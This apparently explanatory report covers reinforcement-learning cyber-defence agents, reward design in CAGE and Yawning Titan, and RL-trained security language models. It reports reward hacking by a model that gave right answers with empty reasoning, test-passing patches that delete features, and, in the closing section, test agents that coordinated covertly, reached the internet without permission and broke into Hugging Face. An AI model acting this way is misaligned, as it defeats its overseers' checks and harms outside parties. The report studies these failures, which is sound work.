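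The researchers published VIRA's responses to three stages of the attack. When the attacker installed a channel for controlling a machine remotely, VIRA dismissed one alert and then blocked that machine from reaching the target by the route the attack was using. When the attacker scanned the network for other machines, VIRA imposed a broader block. When the attacker tried to guess passwords for remote login, VIRA again dismissed an alert and imposed a narrow block. The researchers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's.

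This shows that an agent trained in a simulation can read alerts from physical equipment and act on them sensibly, but it is weak evidence that the agent is a good defender. The researchers did not report how many attacks they ran, how fast the agent responded or how often it blocked something harmless. They also claimed that the agent achieved recovery, but the published actions only dismiss alerts and block connections. They did not compare the agent with fixed rules on the test rig. A rule that blocks the source of any confirmed attack might have made much the same choices, so the test does not show that learning helped.

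### From test rigs to ships and drones

By early 2025, some of the other projects had also left their original simulators. The engineering company BMT and the consultancy ADSP had moved the ship agents onto a system at Dstl that closely represents the Royal Navy's control systems. In February, Frazer-Nash described this as "what we believe to be a world first" for the automated defence of a military control system, and in May its *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) called it "a world-first demonstration" without that qualification. Neither account gives the number of attacks the agents stopped.

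The agents trained on GPT-4's networks were moved to an emulated network of virtual machines running real software. Miles explains in *AI vs. AI* that the defender acts through a commercial security program from Elastic, and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, a tool that professional testers use to imitate intruders. The team designed its simulator around the actions these tools can perform, so an agent's choices correspond to the same actions in the simulator and on the emulated network. The team estimates that training in simulation first is more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system.

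VIRA went furthest, with Exalens and Frazer-Nash installing it on a Dstl drone system. Frazer-Nash says the first field trials "showed successful integration for cyber responses". That means the agent could operate the drone system's defences, but it doesn't establish that the agent stopped an attack in the field.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a similar programme, CASTLE. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025) describes three strands of work, on attacking agents, defending agents and the two combined. The strands are planned to move through three phases towards deployment, using both simulated and emulated networks. The defence company BAE Systems worked with CASTLE teams to test ARCD agents against unfamiliar attackers and network layouts. These descriptions cover CASTLE's plans and do not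 document an agent defending a working network.

The table gives the highest level of deployment described for each system.

| System | What it defended | Level of deployment | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ARCD agent | Small network in PrimAITE | Simulator only | Higher reward than expert rules in about half of cases |
| Co-Decyber | Military convoy | Simulator only | Better than random actions |
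| Ship control agents | Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy control system | Test network | Demonstrated, no figures |
| VIRA | Test rig, then a Dstl drone system | Field test | Suitable responses on the rig; successful integration on the drones |
| Agents trained on GPT-4's networks | Virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | Emulation | First successful transfer from simulation |
| Odin | Nothing; it attacks | Simulator only | Reached its target on a ten-machine network |
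| Dudman and Bull's agent | CAGE Challenge 4 network | Simulator only | Matched or beat ordinary agents |

Companies sell software that responds to attacks automatically. Frazer-Nash says such software has traditionally followed "playbooks", fixed rules for what to do after each kind of alert. Some vendors have begun to use machine learning to choose a response, but machine learning includes many methods besides reinforcement learning, so an advertisement for an "AI" defender is not evidence that the product uses reinforcement learning. Lohn and colleagues found that trade secrecy makes it hard to tell what commercial systems can do and why they act as they do. A company could therefore be using reinforcement learning without outsiders knowing.

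### Obstacles to production use

The simplest obstacle is the number of possible actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that edits a firewall's list of rules. For each change, the agent chooses whether to create or delete a rule, whether the rule allows or denies traffic, and which two machines, protocol and port it applies to. A network of 20 machines with two protocols and ten ports has 2 × 2 × 20 × 19 × 2 × 10, or 30,400, possible changes, and real networks can have thousands of machines.

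Competition entries have been far smaller. In CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier round, the simulated network had 13 computers and the defender had 158 possible actions, of which the winning entry considered only 36. Lohn and colleagues counted about 21,000 adjustable parameters across that entry's neural networks, compared with 159 million in an agent that learned to play the video game Dota 2. They take this as a sign that defence agents could grow much larger. But the Dota 2 agent took ten months to train, and a company's network and the attacks on it could change a good deal in that time.

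Vyas and colleagues turned the general problem into a checklist and applied it to 15 published defenders. Each defender was built for its developers' own simulated or emulated network, and some were not based on reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the criteria that matter most for deployment.

| Criterion | Defenders that met it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Plans a sequence of actions, not a single response | 15 |
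| Adapts when parts of the network are added or removed | 9 |
| Keeps its performance when moved from simulation to a real network | 3 |
| Trains against an attacker that also makes its own decisions | 3 |
| Can explain its decisions | 2 |
| Keeps learning | 0 |
| Faces attacks on the learning algorithm itself | 0 |

The defenders do best on criteria that researchers can meet in a simulator. Even the nine that adapted to a changed network mostly did so in simulations, which leave out much of what happens when someone reconfigures a real network.

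The criterion on continued learning is debatable for a deployable agent because, as discussed earlier, attackers may manipulate its rewards. Miles expects military agents to get few updates anyway, because they will often run on equipment with poor connections and strict safety limits. Dudman and Bull likewise assume that an agent will finish training before release.

If an agent can't keep learning after deployment, it has to be ready for attackers it didn't face in training. BAE Systems tested this by training a new attacker to beat a given defender and measuring how many more points it scored than with its previous tactics. Miles reports that in CAGE Challenge 2, the new attacker initially scored 39.5 points more. The team then trained several generations of attackers and defenders against each other and combined the best defenders. Against this combined defender, the new attacker scored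 12.5 points less than with its previous tactics, so its training had found nothing better, although a more capable attacker might still do so.

People also have to decide what an agent may do without approval. Lohn and colleagues note that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step, but that some actions, such as wiping someone's computer, are risky enough to justify waiting. They suggest levels of autonomy like those for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. An agent might then be allowed to block a single connection on its own but need permission to shut down a payroll server.

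The interviewed experts wanted operators to be able to see what an agent is doing, redirect or stop it, and review its decisions later. Reviewing decisions is difficult when the agent is a neural network, because its actions are easy to log but its reasons are not.

The agent itself also becomes a target. If it runs on the machines it defends, an intruder may be able to copy it and study its weaknesses. It would also have to be small enough not to slow them down. Running it in a separate data centre would protect it better, but an intruder could then try to cut or alter the messages between the agent and the network.

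### One agent for networks of different sizes

An ordinary defence agent fits only the computer network it trained on, because its neural network has a fixed number of inputs for alerts and outputs for actions. In CAGE Challenge 4, an agent protecting 16 machines needs 32 inputs and 64 outputs, since it can take four actions on each machine. An agent protecting 48 machines needs 96 inputs and 192 outputs. If an organisation buys more computers than the design allows for, someone has to build and train a larger neural network.

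Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, designed a set of extensions called TERLA to avoid this. TERLA first turns the alerts into a graph, a diagram of machines and the links between them. A graph neural network, which can process a graph of any size, then summarises it as a list of 70 numbers. The list is the same length for 16 machines or 48, so the part of the agent that chooses actions doesn't have to change.

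TERLA also has a fixed set of five actions: do nothing, check the least compromised machine for malware, remove the attacker from the most compromised machine, restore that machine, or put a decoy on it. A hand-written rule then picks the machine. It ranks machines with both process and connection alerts as most compromised, followed by those with only a process alert, those with only a connection alert, and those with neither. If several machines tie, the rule picks the first on the list.

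TERLA therefore learns what to do and when, but not which machine to act on. This makes learning much easier, but the agent inherits any weakness in the rule that chooses the machine. For example, if two false alerts make a clean machine look like the worst case, an instruction to restore will wipe that machine, while an infected one with a single alert is left until later.

If an agent requests an action while a previous one is still running, the simulator silently replaces the request with doing nothing, so the agent would learn as if the requested action had been carried out. Dudman and Bull therefore withheld new observations until the agent was free to act. They also trained it on a simpler reward than the competition's, but scored every defender on the competition's reward. The scores are averages over 100 simulated missions, and scores closer to zero are better.

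| Defender | Average score | Improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 0% |
| Ordinary agents with TERLA's reward and waiting rule | −6,300 | 5% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Ordinary agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Separate TERLA agents for each part of the network | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, copied to every part | −2,048 | 69% |

The separate TERLA agents were no better than ordinary ones, since the 52-point gap between them is well within the variation between missions. But they acted only 6 to 7 percent of the time, compared with about a third for ordinary agents, which matters on a network where every action can interrupt someone's work. The single shared agent was clearly better than both. It probably benefited from practising on every part of the network, and it settled on a policy in about a third of the training time some of the separate agents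 needed.

The experiment doesn't fully test the claim that TERLA can defend new networks without retraining. The shared agent trained on the same five parts of the network that it later defended, although the number of active machines varied between missions. It therefore handled different sizes with one neural network, but it never faced an unfamiliar layout. The agents trained on GPT-4's designs were tested on unfamiliar layouts. In another early ARCD result, agents trained on nine machines won 88 percent of the time on a network of 50, although the researchers said they still had to confirm it.

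TERLA also can't block traffic between zones. The best entries in the competition scored higher by using hand-written strategies or sharing information between agents. Dudman and Bull recommend testing TERLA next on an emulated network with real detection software, where it would advise human defenders before being allowed to act alone.

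## Reward functions for network defence, and what they overlook

Cyber gym designers, unlike carmakers, publish their reward functions, so anyone can work out which behaviour the functions favour. Much of the published research uses CybORG, the gym behind the CAGE challenges, or the simpler Yawning Titan. Every agent in this section defended only simulated networks.

### The CAGE 2 reward

TTCP, a defence research partnership of the five countries behind CAGE Challenge 4, runs the competitions. The team CardiffUni won the second, which ran from April to July 2022, according to TTCP's *cage challenge* page. CybORG's designers had described a matching emulator built from virtual machines, but *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the public release contains only the simulator.

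In CAGE 2, the agent defends a factory network. The attacker starts on one of five user machines, has to pass through the enterprise servers, and tries to disrupt the operational server that the factory depends on. Breaking into a machine usually gives the attacker limited, user-level access, which it can escalate to root access (full control). If the attacker has only user-level access, the agent can remove it without a penalty. Once the attacker has root access, the agent has to restore the whole machine.

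Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the official reward for each step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i.

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers on which the attacker has root access. If the defender restores a machine in that step, r is 1, and if the attacker disrupts the operational server, i is 1. Each is otherwise 0. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker always holds its starting machine, which the defender can't clear. If the attacker has root access on that machine, two other ordinary machines and one server, an idle defender loses 0.2 + 1, or 1.2 points a step.

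### When it pays to leave an intruder alone

Suppose the attacker gains root access on one more user machine and goes no further. The defender loses 0.1 points for each step the attacker stays there, or 1 point once for restoring the machine. Restoring it therefore saves 1 point overall with 20 steps left, breaks even with 10, and loses an extra half point with 5.

The defender's observations don't include a clock, so a policy without memory can't tell when the last ten steps begin. But the same arithmetic applies to how long a restored machine stays clean. If the attacker can return from its starting machine and regain root access within five steps, each restoration loses the defender 1 point and saves at most 0.5. As long as the attacker doesn't spread, the defender then scores higher by leaving the attacker alone, however long the mission lasts.

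Attackers can spread from user machines to servers, and the penalty for a compromised server is 1 point a step. An agent could therefore learn to protect user machines to avoid later penalties, but it would have to connect a penalty on a server with a user machine it neglected many steps earlier. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that this biases agents towards restoring servers and neglecting the machines through which attackers reach them. They also object that the penalty for root access on an operational host is only 0.1, the same as on a user machine, although the attacker is much closer to its target there.

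The official formula does not penalise user-level access and has no term for stolen data. An intruder could therefore have user-level access to several machines and read whatever their users can read while the score stays at 0, which *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes as a perfect defence.

Yawning Titan's published reward has a similar gap. Bates and colleagues list some of its values, including −1 for restoring a machine, −10 for isolating one and +0.5 for doing nothing. The defender also loses 1 point for each compromised machine, but only when the attacker holds more than 30 percent of the network. On these terms alone, a defender with three of its ten machines compromised gains half a point per step for doing nothing and loses a point for restoring one, though the reward's other terms could change this result. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the size of the values.

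### Changing the size of the penalties

Three years earlier, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, tested how much the numbers in the CAGE 2 reward matter. They trained the competition winner's agent design 15 times on each of several altered rewards, then scored all the agents with the official reward over 100-step missions.

CAGE 2 has two scripted attackers. B-line is programmed with the network's layout and heads for the operational server, while Meander explores the network and tries to take over each part before moving on to the next.

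| Reward used in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Official penalties | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| All but the smallest penalty multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Official, plus 0.1 for each step without a penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Official, plus 1 for each step without a penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |

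Dividing every penalty by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it more than doubled the losses against the Meander attacker, so the agents must have learned less well from the smaller penalties. Bates and colleagues suggest that the reward signal became too weak.

The unequal scaling, in contrast, does change which behaviour the reward favours. If the penalty for restoring a machine was raised along with the other 1-point penalties, it equalled the total penalty for leaving an intruder on a user machine for 100 steps, the whole mission. An agent trained on that reward has little reason to clear user machines for their own sake, which may explain the poor result against an attacker that goes through all of them.

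Adding a bonus for quiet steps made little difference. The researchers considered whether agents might game the bonus by not scanning machines that could be compromised, and report that this didn't happen. The tactic probably couldn't have worked, because the official penalties depend on what the attacker actually holds, not on what the defender has noticed.

### Counting compromises within a step

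Scoring every agent with the official reward makes them comparable, but it assumes that this reward measures defence well. Most earlier researchers made the same assumption, judging agents by the average reward they earned, usually from the function they had trained on. A flaw in that function then affects both the training and the test. Bates and colleagues criticised this practice in their 2026 paper and also found a gap in the timing of the rewards.

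In both gyms, each step consists of a move by the attacker and a move by the defender, normally in that order. The gym computes the reward after both moves, so if the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, the reward is calculated as though nobody had broken in. An agent that repairs every break-in immediately can therefore earn the same reward for the state of the network as one that prevents every break-in, although a real intruder might have copied files before the repair.

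Their ground-truth score for step t is

Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end),

where m_intra is the number of compromised machines between the two moves and m_end the number at the end. If two machines are compromised, the attacker takes a third and the defender restores one, the usual count is 2 and the ground-truth score is 3. The researchers average this score over a mission, and lower is better.

An agent's reward can differ greatly from how well it defends the network. In one set of Yawning Titan experiments, agents received 1 point for each step that ended with a clean network, and they earned all 100 points available. But according to the ground-truth score, the attacker had taken over a machine in 90 percent of steps.

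### Testing five rewards

Bates and colleagues then compared simple and complicated rewards. In Yawning Titan, they used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines arranged in a line. The attacker entered at a fixed point, attacked in 90 percent of steps and never failed. The defender could scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version it could also place a decoy. The attacker always moved first, the defender always moved first, or the order alternated so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row.

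They trained 25 agents with PPO for each combination of reward, network size and order, and tested the final policies over 1,000 missions of 100 steps. They repeated the comparison with B-line as the attacker in MiniCAGE, a much faster version of CAGE 2 that Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CybORG++*.

The results below are average ground-truth scores, with decoys available. In MiniCAGE, the clean-network bonus also required the attacker to be confined to the user machines, and a penalty for disruption of the operational server replaced the penalty for total loss.

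| Reward | Yawning Titan, all sizes | 10 machines | 50 machines | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a clean network | 2.69 | 0.63 | 9.75 | 1.29 |
| +1 for a clean network, −1 for total loss | 2.00 | 0.85 | 6.58 | 1.35 |
| −1 for total loss | 10.29 | 7.47 | 26.76 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | 3.21 | 17.78 | Not tested |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus charges for actions (in MiniCAGE, the official reward) | 6.21 | 4.03 | 16.06 | 1.41 |

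(One published figure must be a mistake, because it puts an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five. The reward concerned is the one with charges for actions, and its overall average in the table fits a value of about 1.7.)

The top three rewards are sparse and the other two are dense. The sparse rewards that include the clean-network bonus did best overall, and their advantage was greatest in large networks. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these rewards reached the best possible score, 0.9, while none of the agents trained on the dense rewards did.

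The alternating order was much harder for the agents. With 50 machines, agents trained on the bonus and the penalty together still had 18 compromised machines on average, compared with 32 for those trained on the penalty for each machine. Some agents did far better, and the best averaged 0.94 compromised machines, so a reliable defence was possible but agents rarely learned it. Bates and colleagues recommend the alternating order as the default because real intruders can act at any time.

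### When sparse rewards work

A Yawning Titan mission starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent rewarded for a clean network earns the reward from the beginning and has to learn how to keep it. By contrast, a car rewarded only for arriving has to reach its destination by chance before it gets any reward.

The penalty for total loss fails for the opposite reason. As the agent improves, it loses the whole network less often, until it almost never receives the penalty and has nothing more to learn from. Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward has to match the goal and come up often enough during training. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

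They also tested whether the use of positive numbers explained the result. In the ten-machine network, a reward of 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise worked almost as well as a reward of 1 for a clean network and 0 otherwise. Rewarding each clean machine worked about as badly as penalising each compromised one.

They blame much of the difference on dense rewards pushing agents towards poor strategies. This is plausible for rewards that penalise actions, but it doesn't explain the result for the plain penalty of 1 point per compromised machine. That reward is almost the ground-truth score with the sign reversed, so a policy that maximised it would normally score well. Agents trained on it nevertheless left three times as many machines compromised as those trained on the bonus and the penalty together, probably because they failed to learn the behaviour it rewarded.

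Dense rewards may do worse in larger networks partly because their values are so large. In a 50-machine network, the dense penalty can reach 50 points a step, while the sparse rewards stay between −1 and 1. Bates and colleagues found that in their version of PPO, large errors in the value network can use up the limit on each update and leave little room for improving the policy. This happened when they shifted the sparse reward by a constant, and they had to modify PPO before they could compare the shifted versions. Dense penalties could cause the same problem, which would be consistent with the result in the two-machine network, where the penalties stay small and the dense rewards did about as well as the sparse ones.

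None of the additional tests divides the penalty by the number of machines, which would show how much the size of the penalty matters. But the explanation can't be specific to PPO, because the sparse rewards with a bonus also did better with DQN, another common algorithm.

### Fewer compromised machines or a safer factory?

The difference in MiniCAGE is small (1.29 compromised machines against 1.41), and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. The two kinds of agent differed much more in what they protected. The figures below are averages per 100-step mission.

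| | Clean-network bonus | Official CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Root access on user machines | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Root access on enterprise servers | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Root access on the operational server | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Machines restored | 66 | 86 |

Agents trained on the bonus mostly confined the attacker to user machines, where they made 63 of their 66 restorations. Agents trained on the official reward restored user machines only 16 times, as one might expect when the reward makes clearing them hardly worthwhile. Bates and colleagues consider the policy trained on the bonus better aligned with the goals of network security.

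The factory's owner might disagree, because agents trained on the bonus let the attacker disrupt the operational server, its target, about nine times as often. In the worst 5 percent of cases, they also had a worse ground-truth score, 3.11 against 2.02 for agents trained on the official reward. The ground-truth score is itself a proxy, since it counts a receptionist's laptop and the operational server equally. Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might reduce the disruptions, but doubt that anyone would accept a defence that keeps an intruder busy next to a critical server.

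Neither the clean-network bonus nor the ground-truth score accounts for disruption to users. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on the bonus restored a machine in all 100 steps, while those trained on the penalty for each machine did so in 88. The claim that sparse rewards make agents use disruptive actions sparingly therefore holds in MiniCAGE but not in that experiment. Even in MiniCAGE, the agents restored a machine in two out of three steps.

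The agents trained on the official reward were also weak in this comparison. In MiniCAGE they scored −0.99 a step, or −99 over a mission, while the retrained competition winner from the 2023 study scored about −16 against the same kind of attacker. An agent that scores −16 can't restore 86 machines in a mission, because the restorations alone would subtract 86 points. MiniCAGE is a rewrite, but Emerson and colleagues found that six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders earned nearly identical rewards in it and in the original. The 2026 experiments used default training settings, so they show that sparse rewards can do better with little tuning, but not that an agent trained on a sparse reward would beat the best agents trained on the official one.

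### Bugs that changed the scores

A defence agent can also score well because of mistakes in the simulator. Emerson and colleagues corrected a number of them in CAGE 2. Some decoys didn't work as intended, and some machines resisted attacks that should have succeeded. The penalty for a break-in was reliable only for certain kinds of attack, so its size could depend on how the intruder got in. The defender's observations sometimes failed to show a break-in. *CybORG plus plus*, the documentation for the corrected version, adds that the simulator reported every removal of an intruder as successful, whether or not it had worked.

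Such bugs can affect an agent's score. The winning agent scored −13.76 against B-line over 100 steps in the competition. In August 2022 the code received two corrections, one for a bug that made an attack fail on two of the user machines. When Bates and colleagues retrained the agent on the corrected version for their 2023 study, it scored −15.99, about 16 percent worse. Retraining it on the old version restored the original score. Two machines that are harder to attack would help almost any defender, so the better score doesn't mean that the agent had learned to exploit the bug.

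The one suspected case of exploitation involves the winner of the first CAGE challenge. Its training included a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, which nearly doubled its score against B-line. In 2023 curiosity made the retrained CAGE 2 agent slightly worse, scoring −18.1 with it and −16.0 without it. Bates and colleagues suggest that curiosity may have helped the earlier agent find unorthodox strategies that took advantage of bugs, but they did not examine that agent's behaviour. They also offer another explanation, that the newer agent had less to explore because it chose decoys in a better way.

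The rules allowed designers to take advantage of the competition's scripted attackers, and some did. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that any attacker scanning two different machines in the first four steps must be Meander. Their system checks for this on the fourth step, then hands over to a defender trained against the attacker it identified. Kiely and colleagues found that agents split into specialists this way generally did best in CAGE 2. Part of these agents' success came from telling two known scripts apart, which would be little help against an unfamiliar intruder.

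### An undocumented charge in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 has a broader reward, which penalises work that simulated users lose and services they can't reach, as well as the attacker's disruption. But Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts a point for every request to restore a machine, which the reward tables in the challenge's instructions don't mention. (The paper on H-MARL Expert, one of the two defenders they tested, does mention it.)

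The simulator deducts points for a restoration request even when it discards the request because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. The other defender, KEEP, normally waits until it is free. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that makes KEEP wait, its score fell by about 100 points a mission, almost entirely because of deductions for restorations that never took place.

The penalty for restoring machines also affects how the defenders compare. H-MARL Expert scored about 51 points better than KEEP, and 40 of those points came from smaller restore penalties. This may be a real advantage, since wiping a machine disrupts its user. But someone who read only the official reward tables would probably attribute the whole difference to better network protection.

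Small differences between scores are even less informative. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the official test doesn't control that randomness, so its average over 100 missions has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard. Scores vary more between training runs. Three agents trained with a repaired version of KEEP's method scored between −317 and −190.

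### What earlier scores and simulators can't show

A CAGE score measures how well an agent did under one version of the rules against a particular set of attackers, but it doesn't reliably show which of two agents would let fewer intruders in. In the MiniCAGE experiments, agents trained on the clean-network bonus had the best ground-truth score. When Bates and colleagues scored them with the official reward, however, they got −1.37 a step, worse than the −0.99 for agents trained on that reward. (The published counts of actions and break-ins imply a better score for the bonus-trained agents, about −0.73, so the two sets of figures may describe different agents.) Bates and colleagues recommend re-evaluating earlier results where possible.

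For CAGE 4 this means rerunning the agents, because the official test doesn't record the true state of the network at each step. Changing the attacker can matter as much as changing the score. When Rice and colleagues used an attacker that concentrated on causing disruption, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116.

They know of no defender in production whose responses were trained with reinforcement learning, so they have no results from everyday use to compare with the simulations. The trials on test networks described earlier didn't compare reward functions. Real intruders adapt, act at any moment and sometimes stay hidden for months. Nobody can compute a ground-truth score on a working network, because that would require knowing about every compromised machine. Developers can still train a policy on this score in a simulator, where that information is available, and then freeze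 the policy.

The clean-network bonus scales poorly, even in a simulator. If each machine is clean 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, a network of 50 machines is completely clean about 95 percent of the time, but a network of 5,000 less than 1 percent of the time. An agent defending the larger network would rarely receive the bonus, even if it was doing a good job. It would receive a separate bonus for each part of the network more often, but the designers would have to decide how much each part was worth.

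## Language-model security agents trained with reinforcement learning

Agents in cyber gyms choose from a fixed list of actions. Language models can do security work that has no such list, including explaining vulnerabilities, labelling alerts and rewriting faulty code, and developers now train some of these models by reinforcement learning too. The model is the policy, its state is the question plus any material it has gathered, and its action is the text it writes next.

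### Rewards that a program can check

In many security tasks, software can check the outcome without a human judge. Developers call the resulting score a verifiable reward and the program that awards it a verifier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites these rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to models that reason step by step. Unlike the learned evaluators that some developers of driving systems use, a verifier with fixed rules has no learned errors for a policy to exploit, but it checks only what its author thought to include.

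| Task | What earns the reward | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a test program | Submitting the flag, a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences | Whether the model got the flag by the intended route |
| Reproduce a crash | An input that makes the program crash | Whether this is the reported fault or a different one |
| Repair a vulnerability | The exploit fails and the tests pass | Damage to anything that has no test |
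| Label an alert or a detection rule | The label matches the stored answer | Whether the reasoning was sound, or the stored answer right |

*Minerva* (2026) describes a research model trained on labelled examples, some of which are detection rules for security products such as Microsoft Sentinel and Splunk. The model has to identify the attack technique that each rule detects by its code in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A verifier extracts the model's final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the stored code.

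The two systems described next, from Cisco and Team Atlanta, both train with GRPO, the method in Nvidia's driving tools that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model gives five answers and the verifier awards each 1 or 0. If three are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. If only one is right, its advantage is 2. If all five are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A single success on a hard question is therefore reinforced most strongly, whether the model solved the problem or found a way to get the reward without solving it.

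### Right answers with empty reasoning

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning answers questions about threats and vulnerabilities, writing out its reasoning first. Anyone can download the model, but that isn't evidence that security teams rely on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained it to imitate about two million worked answers, as they describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of security questions, mathematics and instruction-following, with a verifier for each kind of task giving a pass-or-fail reward.

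The model learned to exploit this reward by giving correct final answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, and sometimes with the reasoning left out. In one pattern, its entire reasoning for every question was the word "No". The verifier checked only the final answer, so it gave these responses full marks.

Yang and colleagues add that their training method favoured short answers when all else was equal. This is probably because GRPO averages over the tokens (word fragments) in each answer, so each token in a correct 50-token answer gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token answer. The team kept this averaging because long stretches of gibberish could dominate the training when every token counted equally. If one answer has 4,000 tokens and four others have 250 each, the long one then makes up 80 percent of the total, compared with 20 percent when every answer counts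 equally.

To stop the gaming, the team added a penalty for badly formatted responses. A program checks that the reasoning is present and is neither too short nor too repetitive. This should prevent one-word reasoning, but the program can't detect whether a long, varied passage has anything to do with the answer. Yang and colleagues argue that analysts need to audit how such a model reached its conclusion, so this is a serious limitation. Analysts may trust an answer more when it comes with plausible filler than when the only reasoning given is "No".

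On one benchmark, the model matched vulnerabilities to the right type of underlying weakness 75.3 percent of the time, better than any of the 18 models the team compared it with. But the team's benchmarks score only the final answer, as the original reward did, so a model with empty reasoning could have done equally well.

### Learning which code to read before a repair

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair software vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026), a review of the entries, describes Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, as an ensemble of many tools and agents. The agents worked in a test environment, where they repaired faults in the competition's copies of programs such as curl and Wireshark.

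The team used reinforcement learning to train one part of the patching system, a model that decides which pieces of code to look up. This selection is needed because a large program doesn't fit into a language model's input. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own account, reports an experiment in which an agent tried 20 times to repair a flaw in the web server Nginx. Only 5 of its patches compiled when it couldn't see the definitions of two data structures, compared with 18 when it could.

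The trained model asks for pieces of code over several turns. A general-purpose language model then writes the patch from what it has collected. The reward is

R = λ_fmt × R_fmt + λ_snd × R_snd,

where the two λs are weights. R_fmt, which the model can earn at every turn, is for a request in the right format that names code properly. R_snd comes only at the end and depends on whether the patched program compiles, still works and no longer has the vulnerability.

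In a practice case, a program compared a number with the size of a memory area instead of the count of valid entries. The correct limit was in a different file. The trained model requested the relevant definition on its second turn, and the patch-writing model then used the right limit. Patches written without that definition failed to compile or contained faulty logic.

The retrieval model doesn't write patches, so its reward depends on another model's skill. It loses the reward for soundness if the other model makes a mistake, even when it collected exactly the right code. When the other model writes a bad patch that passes the checks, training reinforces whatever requests the retrieval model made beforehand.

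### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Suppose a document viewer has a flaw in the code that reads embedded fonts, and none of its 200 tests opens a document with an embedded font. The reward is 1 if the known exploit fails and all the tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

| Patch | Exploit fails | Tests pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the size of a font before loading it | Yes | Yes | 1 |
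| Deletes support for embedded fonts | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Rejects only the exact file used in the exploit | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Refuses to open any document | Yes | No | 0 |

The second patch breaks many users' documents, and with the third, an attacker can still exploit the flaw by changing one byte of the file. Both patches receive the same reward as the proper repair.

Patches that delete the feature are also easier to write than proper repairs. Suppose the model attempts a proper repair 90 times out of 100 and succeeds in 30 percent of those attempts. The other 10 times it deletes the feature, which always passes. At first, the passing patches include 27 proper repairs and 10 deletions, so a reviewer might not worry. But an attempted repair earns 0.3 points on average and a deletion earns 1, so training makes deletion steadily more common.

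A single test with an embedded font would reduce the reward for deletion to 0, but only if someone thinks to write it. Some of the patches that Atlantis submitted in the AI Cyber Challenge failed functionality tests that the teams could not see, so wrong patches do get past a capable team's own checks. The four agents that did most of the patching produced plausible patches for between 49 and 81 percent of the vulnerabilities they attempted. These rates are best read as upper limits on the share of correct patches, because a plausible patch can still be wrong in a way no test covers. They also describe the patching agents in general, so they can't be used to tell whether reinforcement learning made wrong patches more or less common.

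Hidden tests work well for scoring a finished system. But if developers add them to the training reward, the policy starts to adapt to them too, and the developers need another set kept out of training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research.

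OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag. It ran the test without its products' safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
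| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet by an unauthorised route |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop it |
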